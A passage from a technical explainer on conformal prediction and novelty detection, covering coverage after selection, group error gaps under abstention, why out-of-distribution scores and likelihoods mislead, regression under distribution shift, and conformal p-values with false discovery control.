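Checking the error budget would not reveal this problem, because only $0.2 \times 0.4 = 8\%$ of all inputs produce a set that passes the filter and misses the true answer, which is below the tolerated 10%. But among the sets that pass, which are the only ones the doctor sees, four in ten are wrong.

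Filters of this kind arise easily. When a classifier has only two labels, a set that contains both can't be wrong, so all the misses occur in sets with fewer labels. If the tolerated miss rate is 10% and half the cases get both labels, the miss rate among the other half can be 20%. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, mention the prostate biopsy system of Olsson and colleagues as a case where this could matter, because pathologists review the biopsies with large sets and the small sets are treated as reliable. At the 0.1% tolerance in the Olsson test, the error rate among the biopsies not sent to a pathologist could rise only to about 0.13%. The effect would be larger at less strict tolerances.

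Jin and Ren cite a much worse case from drug discovery, an earlier analysis by Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès in which chemists would follow up compounds whose prediction set contained only the label "active". More than 30% of these sets were wrong, although the nominal miss rate was 1%. This can happen when few compounds look promising. Among 10,000 compounds, a 1% miss rate allows 100 misses. If only 300 compounds are labeled only "active" and nearly all the misses are among them, about a third of those compounds are inactive.

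### Comparing an input with others that would have passed

Jin and Ren aim for what they call selection-conditional coverage, the probability that the set contains the true answer given that the input was selected:

$$P(\text{true answer in the set} \mid \text{input selected}) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha .$$

Their method compares a selected input only with calibration inputs that the filter would have selected in its place. For a scan that has passed the filter, the steps are:

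1. Take one calibration scan and swap it with the new scan, so that the calibration scan plays the part of the new one.
2. Run the filter again. Keep the calibration scan if the filter passes it in its new position.
3. Repeat this for every calibration scan, and compute the conformal threshold from the scores of those that were kept.

If the filter uses the diagnoses of the calibration scans, the swap also needs the new scan's diagnosis, which is not yet known. The method then repeats the steps for each possible diagnosis and includes that diagnosis in the set if its score is at or below the threshold computed for it.

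This works because swapping makes the rank argument valid again. Before filtering, the new scan is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$ scans. Learning that it passed the filter rules out the scans that would have failed in its place, but leaves the others equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to hold any rank among the scores that were kept. The proof requires exchangeable data and a filter that does not depend on the order of the calibration scans.

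In the example with two types of input, a calibration set of 1,000 contains about 200 of the harder type. The method keeps these 200 and uses the 181st smallest of their scores as the threshold. Coverage among the selected inputs returns to at least 90%, and the prediction sets become larger. Jin and Ren prove that, if no scores tie, coverage exceeds the target by at most the average of $1/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the number of calibration inputs kept. With 200 kept, the excess is at most half a percentage point. If fewer than nine are kept, the prediction set has to contain every label.

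Some filters also depend on the other new inputs. A hospital might have time to act on only the ten highest-risk of the day's hundred scans. A calibration scan swapped in for one of these ten would still be selected if its risk score were above that of the scan ranked eleventh, so the method keeps every calibration scan above that score. In tests on drug discovery and health risk prediction, Jin and Ren found that ordinary prediction sets covered selected cases too rarely under some filters and more often than necessary under others. Their own sets met the target in each case and were sometimes smaller than the ordinary ones.

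### When earlier decisions affect the filter

Selection is harder to correct for when inputs arrive one at a time and the filter depends on earlier decisions. Suppose a clinic lets its system diagnose a new scan only if at least eight of the previous ten were clear. Whenever the system gives a diagnosis, those ten scans are clearer than usual, while the new one is an ordinary scan that may well be blurred. A threshold calibrated on those ten will exclude too many diagnoses, so the set of diagnoses the system returns will leave out the correct one too often.

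Sale and Ramdas (2025), in *Online Selective Conformal Prediction*, showed that several existing ways of choosing the calibration data fail for this reason. Bao and colleagues proposed one of them in 2024, with a claimed proof of selection-conditional coverage. Their method uses an earlier input only if the filter in force at that time would have treated it and the new input alike. That comparison isn't enough, because the earlier input could also have influenced later decisions.

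Sale and Ramdas propose a stricter condition. They use an earlier input for calibration only if it passes the current filter and every past filter would have made the same decision about it as about the new input. Exchangeability then holds, but few inputs may qualify. They ran each method a million times in a simulation with 10 stored inputs, 20 arriving inputs and a tolerated miss rate of 40%. The stricter method achieved exactly the target coverage, but about 18% of its prediction intervals were infinitely long because too few inputs qualified.

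A looser variant, which compares only the most recent decisions, produced fewer infinite intervals. Among the older methods, the only one that kept its guarantee used a separate stored dataset that had no influence on the filter. A developer with enough stored data can therefore avoid the problem, although few of the stored inputs may pass a narrow filter. Sale and Ramdas show that combining the methods by applying the simple rule to the stored data and the strict rule to the arriving data breaks exchangeability again.

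### Setting the filter and the prediction sets together

Jin and Ren let the user choose the filter. In *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Xu, Guo and Wei (2026; first released December 2025) also set the filter, so that the system meets both a minimum answer rate $\xi$ and a maximum risk $\alpha$. They first choose the confidence threshold at which the system would answer at least a share $\xi$ of the calibration inputs and the new input taken together. They then choose the size of the prediction sets using only the calibration inputs that pass this threshold.

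To decide whether to answer a new input, the system uses a threshold computed from both that input and the calibration inputs. A threshold computed from the calibration inputs alone would treat the new input differently from the rest, and the inputs that pass would no longer be exchangeable. Xu and colleagues prove that if a filter treats all $n+1$ inputs alike, those that pass remain exchangeable. The risk among answered inputs is then at most $\alpha$ on average, and the answer rate is at least $\xi$.

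This version has to recompute both thresholds for every new input. The paper also presents a faster version that reuses the same thresholds and gives a high-probability guarantee instead of an exact average one. In experiments on two datasets, both versions met their targets with nearly identical results, though the faster one was slightly more cautious.

A guaranteed minimum answer rate prevents the system from meeting its error target by refusing everything. However, a weak classifier can then meet both the answer rate and the error target only by giving large prediction sets. If "benign or cancer" counts as an answer, a hospital could have an answer rate of 90% and still need a pathologist for most of its scans.

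### Error gaps between groups

Selective risk is the average error across everyone whose input the system answers, so it can fall while the error rate for one group rises. Suppose a diagnostic system sees 1,000 patients in each of two groups and abstains on the 200 cases in each group where it is least confident.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors without abstention | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 20% |
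| Errors among the cases it abstains on | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Errors among the cases it answers | 20 of 800 (2.5%) | 260 of 800 (32.5%) | 17.5% |

Abstention lowers the overall error rate but widens the gap between the groups from 20 to 30 percentage points. The error rate in group B also rises, because the network often assigns high confidence to its wrong predictions for these patients. This can happen if it has learned a shortcut, such as a mark left by one type of scanner, that points to the right diagnosis in group A and the wrong one in group B.

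In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Erik Jones, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues found that abstention could raise average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups. Across five image and text datasets, accuracy in some groups fell as the system abstained more. When they first trained the network to be about equally accurate in every group, the gaps were less of a problem and abstention helped every group.

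A more recent approach certifies a separate threshold for each group. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested it on three small language models answering the 1,172 multiple-choice science questions in the ARC Challenge benchmark. They set a 10% limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence. They grouped the questions as easy, medium or hard, so the results show whether group thresholds work in principle but not whether they protect groups of people.

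One experiment used equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions for calibration, but half of the test questions were hard. Repeating this on many random resamples of the questions showed how often the error rate exceeded 10%. The experiment defined difficulty by the tested model's own confidence, so a second version used a different model to define it.

| Model | One threshold | One per group | One threshold, difficulty from another model | One per group, difficulty from another model |
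|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% | 31% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% | 36% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% | 39% | 7% |

A single threshold often failed in both versions of the experiment, while separate thresholds mostly worked. Gemma's confidence scores ranked its answers poorly, and with such scores even separate thresholds exceeded the limit more than the permitted 5% of the time.

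Certifying each group at 95% confidence doesn't give 95% confidence that all of them are within the limit. Salem and colleagues therefore divide the 5% chance of error among the groups and arrange the groups in a hierarchy. The system first tries the threshold for a question's difficulty level, and falls back on the threshold for a broader group if the first has no certificate or rejects the question. They calibrate the broader threshold only on questions that the narrower ones leave unanswered, since those are harder than average.

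When the mix of questions did not change, this method exceeded the limit in none of 500 resamples for either Qwen or Llama, compared with 11% and 9% for a single threshold. According to the paper, zero in 500 is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.6%. The answer rate fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen and from 70% to 48% for Llama. For Gemma, the method exceeded the limit in 3% of resamples, and the answer rate fell from 29% to 8%.

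The 11% failure rate for a single threshold is surprising, because the calibration and test questions came from the same pool and the certificate should fail at most 5% of the time. The exact binomial bound is valid for any number of questions, so the small calibration set of about 586 questions, which Salem and colleagues blame, is probably not the cause. Two details of the experiment are more likely explanations. First, Salem and colleagues test 100 thresholds and take the most permissive one that passes, without stopping at the first failure as *Learn then Test* does. Second, they record a violation whenever the error rate on the test questions is above 10%, which can happen by chance when the true rate is below 10%.

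The guarantee for the hierarchy has a similar qualification. It is exact if each level has its own calibration questions, which lowered the answer rate by 0.6 to 5.5 percentage points in a separate comparison on the same benchmark. The main results come from a version that reuses questions across levels. Salem and colleagues estimate that this reuse adds less than 1% on average to the chance of a false certificate, but about 34% in the worst case on this benchmark.

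Group certificates also give some protection against shift. If the error rate is at most 10% in every group, it is at most 10% in any mix of them, because the overall rate is a weighted average of the group rates. The guarantee therefore still holds if the proportions of the groups change but the distribution of inputs within each group does not. A new prompt format can change the inputs within a group, and the thresholds then need recalibrating.

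Certifying each group separately requires calibration data from every group. To certify a selective risk of 1% in each of five groups, with 95% confidence that all five certificates are correct, a hospital needs at least 459 answered scans from each group, even if the system makes no errors on them. Collecting that many could take years for a rare group. Until then, the system has to abstain on that group's scans or use a threshold calibrated on a broader population, in which case the rare group's error rate may be much higher than the broader population's.

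## What novelty detectors measure

A classifier's confidence helps a system abstain on hard but familiar inputs, but the system needs a score built for the purpose to recognise inputs from another source. The common novelty scores measure the network's uncertainty, how unusual its internal representation of the input is, or how improbable the input is under a fitted model. None of these is the same as novelty, and researchers use "out of distribution" in several senses.

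### Four meanings of "out of distribution"

Suppose a classifier has learned to tell cats from dogs using ordinary colour photographs. People may call a new image out of distribution because it is improbable under the reference distribution, because it belongs to a class the classifier has no label for, because only its style has changed, or because the classifier gets it wrong. Four example images show how these meanings differ.

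| Image | Improbable | New class | Changed in style only | Wrongly answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An aeroplane | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A pencil drawing of a cat | yes | no | yes | perhaps |
| A photograph of a rare hairless cat | yes | no | no | perhaps |
| An ordinary dog that the classifier calls a cat | no | no | no | yes |

A person would spot the aeroplane, but the classifier can only answer "cat" or "dog". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that it may do so confidently if the image contains features that separate cats from dogs. The drawing has a correct label, so a good classifier should answer it. The hairless cat is rare, but it came from the same source as the other photographs, so flagging it would be a false alarm. A perfect novelty detector would also not flag the misclassified dog.

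### Five scores

Most detectors reuse a trained classifier. Its last layer computes a number $z_c$, called a logit, for each class $c$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The layer before it represents the input as a list of numbers, called the features $h$. In the formulas below, a higher score means the input looks more novel.

The simplest score uses the maximum softmax probability, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016:

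$$s_{\text{softmax}}(x) = 1-\max_c p_c, \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

An input looks novel if the network has no clear favourite among its labels. This is the same confidence that a system can use to abstain on familiar inputs. The energy score uses the logits directly:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{z_c} .$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, while energy also depends on how large the logits are. Logits of 10 for "cat" and 6 for "dog" give 98% confidence in "cat", and so do logits of 2 and −2, but the energies are about −10 and −2. If photographs of cats usually produce a "cat" logit near 10, an image with logits of 2 and −2 has an unusual energy but a normal softmax confidence.

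The Mahalanobis distance compares the input's features with the average features $\mu_c$ of each class:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c) .$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how features normally vary within a class, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where familiar inputs vary little. Suppose two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A deviation of 2 adds 1 to the score in the first feature and 16 in the second.

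A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from $h$ to the $k$-th closest feature vector in the training data, $\|h-h_{(k)}\|$. It doesn't assume that each class forms a single oval cluster, but the system has to store the training features and search them.

The last score needs no classifier. A generative model learns the distribution of inputs without labels and estimates a density $p(x)$ for each new input. The score is $-\log p(x)$, which is high when the estimated density is low.

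### Why a novel image can look probable

Generative models can assign higher likelihoods to novel images than to familiar ones, even though likelihood seems the most direct of these scores. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles, and found that the models assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

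A model can assign novel images a higher likelihood than familiar ones even when it is exactly right about the familiar ones. Suppose a familiar image has 1,000 pixel values, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Novel images have less contrast, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The log-likelihood of an image is a constant minus half the sum of its squared pixel values. That sum is about 1,000 for a familiar image and 250 for a novel one, so the novel image's log-likelihood is about 375 higher. The single image with the highest likelihood is a uniform grey, which the source almost never produces because so many more images have ordinary contrast.

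A detector could also flag likelihoods that are unusually high. That would work here, but Li and colleagues object that there are several ways to define a "typical" input, that they lead to very different detectors, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary. Their more basic objection comes from Bayes' rule. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is novel, the odds that an input $x$ is novel are

$$\frac{P(\text{novel}\mid x)}{P(\text{familiar}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p(x\mid \text{novel})}{p(x\mid \text{familiar})} .$$

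A generative model of familiar inputs estimates only the denominator of the ratio between the density of novel inputs and the density of familiar ones. Ranking inputs by likelihood is correct if novel inputs are spread evenly over the input space, because the numerator is then constant. But whether they are spread evenly depends on the units used to record the inputs. For example, recording brightness on a logarithmic scale changes both densities and can change how inputs rank by likelihood, but it doesn't change the ratio.

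A one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows that a more accurate model of familiar inputs can be worse at detecting novel ones. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, novel ones follow a normal distribution with mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. A detector that uses the exact familiar density ranks a random novel input as more novel than a random familiar one 85.5% of the time. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left of all the data, ranks larger values as more novel and does so 92.1% of the time. The exact model does worse because it also flags very low values, which are hardly ever novel.

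The same thing happened with features a network had computed from ImageNet photographs, where detection improved steadily as Li and colleagues replaced the fitted covariance matrix with a cruder one. The missing numerator can't be estimated from familiar data alone, which is also why the miss rate has no general bound.

### AUROC and the false-positive rate

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of novel inputs caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. If no scores tie, it equals

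$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(X_{\text{novel}}) > s(X_{\text{familiar}})\big)$$

for one randomly chosen input of each kind. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The other common figure, FPR95, is one error rate measured with the other fixed at 5%, but papers differ on which one they fix. OpenOOD, a widely used suite of benchmarks, sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of novel inputs, and reports the false-alarm rate. Li and colleagues set it so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, and report the miss rate. The error budget needs the second version because a maker can choose the false-alarm rate in advance but has to measure the miss rate.

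A detector with a respectable AUROC can still miss many novel inputs. Suppose the scores for familiar and novel inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread. With an AUROC of 0.88, a detector that flags 5% of familiar inputs misses about 49% of novel ones. To reach the 20% miss rate in the earlier hospital example, it would need an AUROC of 0.96. With a 49% miss rate, unflagged errors among the hospital's 10,000 scans would rise from 145 to nearly 220.

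### Near and far novelty

Benchmarks separate near novelty, such as an unfamiliar animal shown to a classifier of other animals, from far novelty, such as handwritten digits. *AOE* (2026) reports results for the softmax score on OpenOOD's two CIFAR benchmarks, averaged over several sets of novel images. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests a newer kind of detector that compares each image with descriptions of familiar and unfamiliar things, using CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its figures here are each for a single test set.

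| Familiar images | Detector | Near: AUROC | Far: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP-based | 84.2% (CIFAR-10) | 99.97% (handwritten digits) |
| ImageNet | CLIP-based | 84.2% (NINCO, a set of unfamiliar objects) | 96.7% (textures) |

The CLIP-based detector is close to perfect on digits but scores well below 0.96 on near novelty. To catch 95% of near-novel images, the softmax detector had to flag 48% of familiar images on CIFAR-10 and 55% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100 it did slightly worse on far novelty than on near novelty, so images that look very different to a person aren't always easier for a network to detect.

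The best score also depends on the novel images. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports average AUROCs on far novelty of 85% for softmax, 89% for energy and 74% for Mahalanobis distance, using ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet. Mahalanobis distance reached 90% on textures, slightly better than energy, but its average was pulled down by 64% on nature photographs and 69% on a general collection of objects.

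The label "far" is applied loosely. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the far-novel images in an older ImageNet suite included a re-encoded copy of an image from ImageNet's validation set. In its tests on 17 image collections, Mahalanobis distance had the best average performance but failed badly on ImageNet, while the detector with the best worst-case result did badly on CIFAR-100 and handwritten digits.

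How a model is trained also affects detection. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods, using eight sets of novel images. Detection improved as classification accuracy rose to about 76%, the level of the ordinary model, and then declined slightly. Some of the training methods that raise accuracy also compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so familiar and novel inputs overlap more. No detector was best for every model. The researchers tuned detectors with adjustable settings on a mixture of familiar and novel images, which a developer facing unknown inputs wouldn't have.

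### Are classifiers answering the wrong question?

Li and colleagues, in a paper extending a 2025 ICML position paper, argue that better scores won't solve the problem. A classifier learns whatever separates its own classes, but training doesn't require it to learn what separates those classes from everything else. Its outputs therefore show whether its representation of an input is atypical or its prediction is uncertain, but not whether the input came from another distribution.

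A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified them with about 95% accuracy. When it was then shown dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', because nothing in training had required the network to tell the two apart. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs as novel with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Even when the features contain the difference between novel and familiar inputs, a detector has to find it among many irrelevant features. On ImageNet, keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those directions required access to the novel images, and the best directions for one set of novel images made detection worse on others.

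A further problem with confidence-based scores is that a network can be uncertain about a familiar image. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is defensible. Confidence-based scores separated these photographs from novel images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks can also be confident about novel images. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, confidence-based scores set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of novel ones.

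Li and colleagues also examine the usual remedies:

- An ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, can flag inputs on which its members disagree. Enough familiar data would make the members agree, although aeroplanes would still exist.
- Training a network to be unsure about a collection of outliers improved detection on most benchmarks for new classes, but cost more than 10% in accuracy on familiar classes whose style had changed.
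- Adding an "anything else" class works when the examples resemble later novelties. A classifier of keyboards and porcupines that had seen cups and skyscrapers as "anything else" recognised bottles and cans as novel, but not hamsters and mice.
- Larger models help slowly. With the largest one they tried, a simple classifier that had seen both familiar and novel examples still had an AUROC more than 5 points short of perfect on a hard near-novelty test.

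They call that last shortfall irreducible, which is too strong. Their reference classifier can only draw a flat boundary through the features of one layer. A more flexible classifier, or one that also used earlier layers, might separate more of the images.

Krumpl and colleagues defend such detectors on practical grounds, noting that they work on an existing network without retraining, leave its accuracy intact and need no novel examples to set up, apart from any tuning. *Beyond the Class Subspace* agrees that training on a single kind of data suppresses signs of a shift. It proposes improving the features by teaching the network to preserve those signs by copying from a second network with broader training.

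Some reported failures also come from faulty tests. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) traced an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of scanned documents to a benchmark that counted memos as novel even though the network and the detector had both been trained on memos. Removing memos from the training data raised the AUROC to 0.911. But the corrected tests partly support Li and colleagues. Across 19 settings, a classifier given labelled novel examples reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it.

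The misspecification argument is convincing against using a single miss rate for every kind of novelty. It is weaker against a detector for a specific shift, such as a new scanner, because a miss rate measured on that scanner's images is useful whatever the score was designed to measure.

### Novelty and error

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2023, that a safety monitor should be judged by the wrong answers it catches, whatever causes them. They call the inputs that a model answers correctly its scope, and want monitors to flag inputs outside that scope instead of inputs outside the reference distribution.

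One study measured how many of a network's errors a perfect novelty detector would catch. It simulated the detector by flagging every novel image and no others, using 27 pairs of familiar and novel image sets with two networks each. When the novel images showed new classes, the median share of errors caught was below 93%, because the detector missed every error on a familiar image. The share was lower when the novel images differed in style or had been altered to fool the network.

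The 93% figure makes novelty detection look too good, because it depends on the proportion of test images that are novel. One of their networks classified ordinary CIFAR-10 images with 93.7% accuracy. In a test with 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 from new classes, it would make 630 errors on the familiar images and 10,000 on the new ones, so a perfect novelty detector would catch 94% of all the errors. If only 500 of 10,000 images were novel, the network would make about 600 errors on familiar images and 500 on novel ones, and the same detector would catch only 46%.

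A perfect novelty detector can also discard correct answers. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the images by a factor of 2, the network still got 80% of them right. A detector that flagged them all would reject about four correct answers for every wrong one.

In a comparison of six monitors, the ranking by how well they detected novelty differed from the ranking by errors caught. The same paper suggests teaching a monitor what safe inputs look like using only the training images that the network gets right. For one monitor, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of flagged images that were real errors stayed at 68%.

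Researchers who test for novelty want almost the opposite behaviour. According to Krumpl and colleagues, a good detector should separate novel images from all familiar ones, including those the model misclassifies, which would show that it responds to a shift and not just to difficulty. Safety engineers also want this, for their own reason. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vehicle developed for Europe that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. Even if the vehicle reads the sign correctly, it is outside the domain that its safety case covers.

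*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitors to camera-based aircraft landing, treats error detection as a refinement of novelty detection because many scores can be used for both. Guérin and colleagues are right about the error budget, because it counts wrong answers. However, a monitor that catches errors well on labelled test images may miss them on inputs nobody has collected, where a novelty flag at least warns that the evidence may no longer apply.

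### Shifts that the inputs did not reveal

Most of these results concern images and labels. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, instead test predictions of numerical quantities, such as the strength of concrete. They compare 12 methods that give an interval meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, on seven public datasets and at three levels of shift:

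1. With no shift, training and test data are random parts of the same sample.
2. Under a soft shift, the test data lean towards one end of some physical variable but still overlap with the training data.
3. Under a hard shift, the test data come from conditions with little or no precedent, such as concrete older than any in the training data.

The researchers tuned every method on training data alone, as an engineer would have to before deployment. Without a shift, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of true values on every dataset. Under hard shift, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an interval. Methods based on decision trees failed because a tree gives a constant answer beyond its last split. In one run on buildings, they predicted the same heating load at 40% glazing as at 25%, the highest glazing level in the training data.

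The twelfth method, weighted conformal prediction, can abstain. It weights each calibration point by the density ratio, an estimate of how much more likely that input is in deployment than under the reference distribution. The new input gets a weight too. If the calibration weights are $w_1,\dots,w_n$ and the new input's weight is $w$, a finite 95% interval requires

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i}{\sum_i w_i + w} \ge 0.95, \qquad\text{or}\qquad w \le \frac{1}{19}\sum_i w_i .$$

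With equal weights, a finite 95% interval requires at least 19 calibration points. If the new input resembles few calibration points, its own weight becomes too large and the interval becomes infinite, which counts as abstaining.

| Dataset | Soft shift: abstained | Soft shift: coverage of answers | Hard shift: abstained | Hard shift: coverage of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 26% | 95% | 97% | 67% |
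| Heating of buildings | 54% | 94% | 100% | none answered |
| Power plant output | 0% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht hull resistance | 76% | 90% | 100% | none answered |
| Ship turbine wear | 0% | 94% | 100% | none answered |
| Aircraft engine life | 1% | 96% | 37% | 97% |
| Air quality sensor | 0% | 97% | 68% | 95% |

Under soft shift, the method abstained on up to 76% of points, although test and training data overlapped. Uneven weights had left the yacht data with the equivalent of only about seven calibration points. Better estimates of the density ratio would not have helped, since using the exact ratio on the six datasets where Lawal and colleagues knew it raised average abstention slightly, from 26% to 28%. Under hard shift on concrete, the method abstained on nearly everything, and its intervals still contained the true value for only 67% of the roughly eight points it answered per run.

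For the engines and the air sensor, the hard shift was mainly a change in the relation between inputs and answers. The engine models were trained on engines with one type of fault and tested on engines that could also develop another, and the sensor readings in the two sets overlapped widely. The air sensor models estimated carbon monoxide and were trained on data from before December 2004, then tested on the following winter. On any single input, at most 1.6% of winter readings fell outside the earlier range, but cold weather and ageing had changed how the readings related to carbon monoxide levels.

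Coverage fell less under these two shifts than under the others. The 11 methods that always answer averaged 81% coverage on them, compared with 46% on the five datasets where they had to extrapolate. But the losses were harder to notice. A Gaussian process is a standard method whose intervals widen away from its training data. In one run, it covered at least 93% of unused data from before December, but between 69% and 74% of winter readings each month from December to March.

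Weighted conformal prediction abstained on 68% of the winter points, so it had detected some change in the mix of sensor readings. Its prediction sets contained the true carbon monoxide level for 95% of the remaining points, but this coverage was not guaranteed, because the relation between the readings and the true level had also changed, and reweighting the readings can't correct for that. Detecting this second change required measurements of the true level from a reference instrument beside the sensor.

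## A detector's own guarantee and how drift breaks it

Familiar inputs alone are enough to guarantee a detector's false-alarm rate, but not its miss rate. The guarantee holds for any novelty score, even one that detects novelty badly.

### Turning a novelty score into a p-value

As in split conformal prediction, the guarantee comes from ranks. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse the version for detectors. The maker sets aside $n$ familiar inputs that played no part in training the detector and records their novelty scores $S_1,\dots,S_n$. The conformal p-value of a new input $x$ with score $s(x)$ is

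$$p(x) = \frac{1+\#\{i : S_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

The p-value of a new input $x$ is small when few calibration inputs look as novel as $x$. If four of 99 calibration scans score at least as high as the new scan, its p-value is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 5/100.

Suppose the new scan is familiar and no scores tie. Its score is then equally likely to hold any of the $n+1$ ranks, counted from the highest, and its p-value is that rank divided by $n+1$. For any level $t$ between 0 and 1,

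$$P\big(p(X)\le t\big) = \frac{\lfloor t(n+1)\rfloor}{n+1} \le t .$$

A detector that flags every input with a p-value of at most 0.05 therefore flags at most 5% of familiar inputs on average. With 99 calibration scans and no ties, the rate is exactly 5%. Ties can only raise the p-value, so the bound still holds.

The proof works for any scoring rule that stays fixed after training. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, warn that some common detectors, including COPOD and ECOD, do not meet this condition as implemented in a widely used software library. The p-values from those implementations therefore have no guarantee.

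### The false-alarm rate for one calibration set

Like the coverage of a prediction set, the 5% is an average over the calibration sets the maker might have collected. The detector's true false-alarm rate varies from one calibration set to another. For independent draws without ties, it follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $\ell = \lfloor \alpha(n+1)\rfloor$ and $\alpha$ is the intended rate.

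With 99 calibration scans and an intended rate of 5%, the true rate at which the detector flags familiar scans follows a Beta(5, 95) distribution across calibration sets, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. The true rate is above 5% for 44% of calibration sets, above 8% for 9% of them, and above 10%, twice the intended rate, for 2.5%.

Strict thresholds need larger calibration sets because few calibration scores lie beyond them. With 1,600 calibration scans and an intended rate of 1%, the true rate still has about a 3% chance of being above 1.5%.

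A maker who needs only one threshold can choose a higher one. With 99 calibration scans, flagging only scans that score above the second-highest calibration score keeps the true false-alarm rate at or below 5% for 96% of calibration sets. The average false-alarm rate falls to 2%, but the detector also catches fewer novel scans.

Bates and colleagues correct every threshold at once, so the maker can choose a threshold afterwards or use the p-values in further tests. Their correction starts from the true share of familiar inputs that score above the $i$-th highest calibration score. Across calibration sets, this share varies like $U_{(i)}$, the $i$-th smallest of $n$ random numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1. They find ceilings $b_1 \le \dots \le b_n$ such that

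$$P\big(U_{(1)}\le b_1,\ \dots,\ U_{(n)}\le b_n\big) \ge 1-\delta ,$$

and replace a p-value of $i/(n+1)$ with $b_i$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set, the corrected p-values are then valid at every level for the set the maker actually has. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a $\delta$ of 10%, one version of the correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046.

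### Controlling the share of false flags

A hospital that checks thousands of scans also wants to know how many of the flagged scans are worth a pathologist's time. In the earlier example of 10,000 scans, the detector flagged only 5% of familiar scans, but more than half of its 875 flags were false alarms. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among the flags.

The standard way to limit it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For $m$ new inputs and a target rate $\alpha$, it has three steps:

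1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$.
3. Flag the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values, or none if there is no such $k$.

The original guarantee for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values all depend on the same calibration scores. If those scores happen to be low, every new input looks more novel. Bates and colleagues prove that the p-values are positively dependent in a way the procedure tolerates, so the false discovery rate stays at or below $\alpha$ on average over calibration sets.

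The procedure can miss an isolated novel input. Suppose a hospital has 999 calibration scans and checks 1,000 new ones with a target of 10%. No p-value can be below 0.001, so step 2 requires $k \times 0.1/1000 \ge 0.001$, which means $k$ is at least 10. The procedure therefore flags either at least ten scans or none. A single lymphoma scan among ordinary ones would almost certainly go unflagged, however strange it looked.

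Bates and colleagues tested the procedure on seven public datasets, with a target false discovery rate of 20% and a refinement that adjusts for the share of novel inputs. The table shows the results for four. "Unlucky" is the false discovery rate that one in ten calibration sets exceeded.

| Dataset | Novel inputs found, ordinary | Novel inputs found, corrected | Unlucky rate, ordinary | Unlucky rate, corrected |
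|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card fraud | 68% | 61% | 23% | 20% |
| Handwritten digits | 42% | 10% | 27% | 17% |
| Mammography | 18% | 6% | 29% | 17% |
| ALOI | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

The correction worked as intended, but it reduced the number of detections on the digits by three quarters. On ALOI, both versions kept the false discovery rate far below the target but found almost none of the novel inputs.

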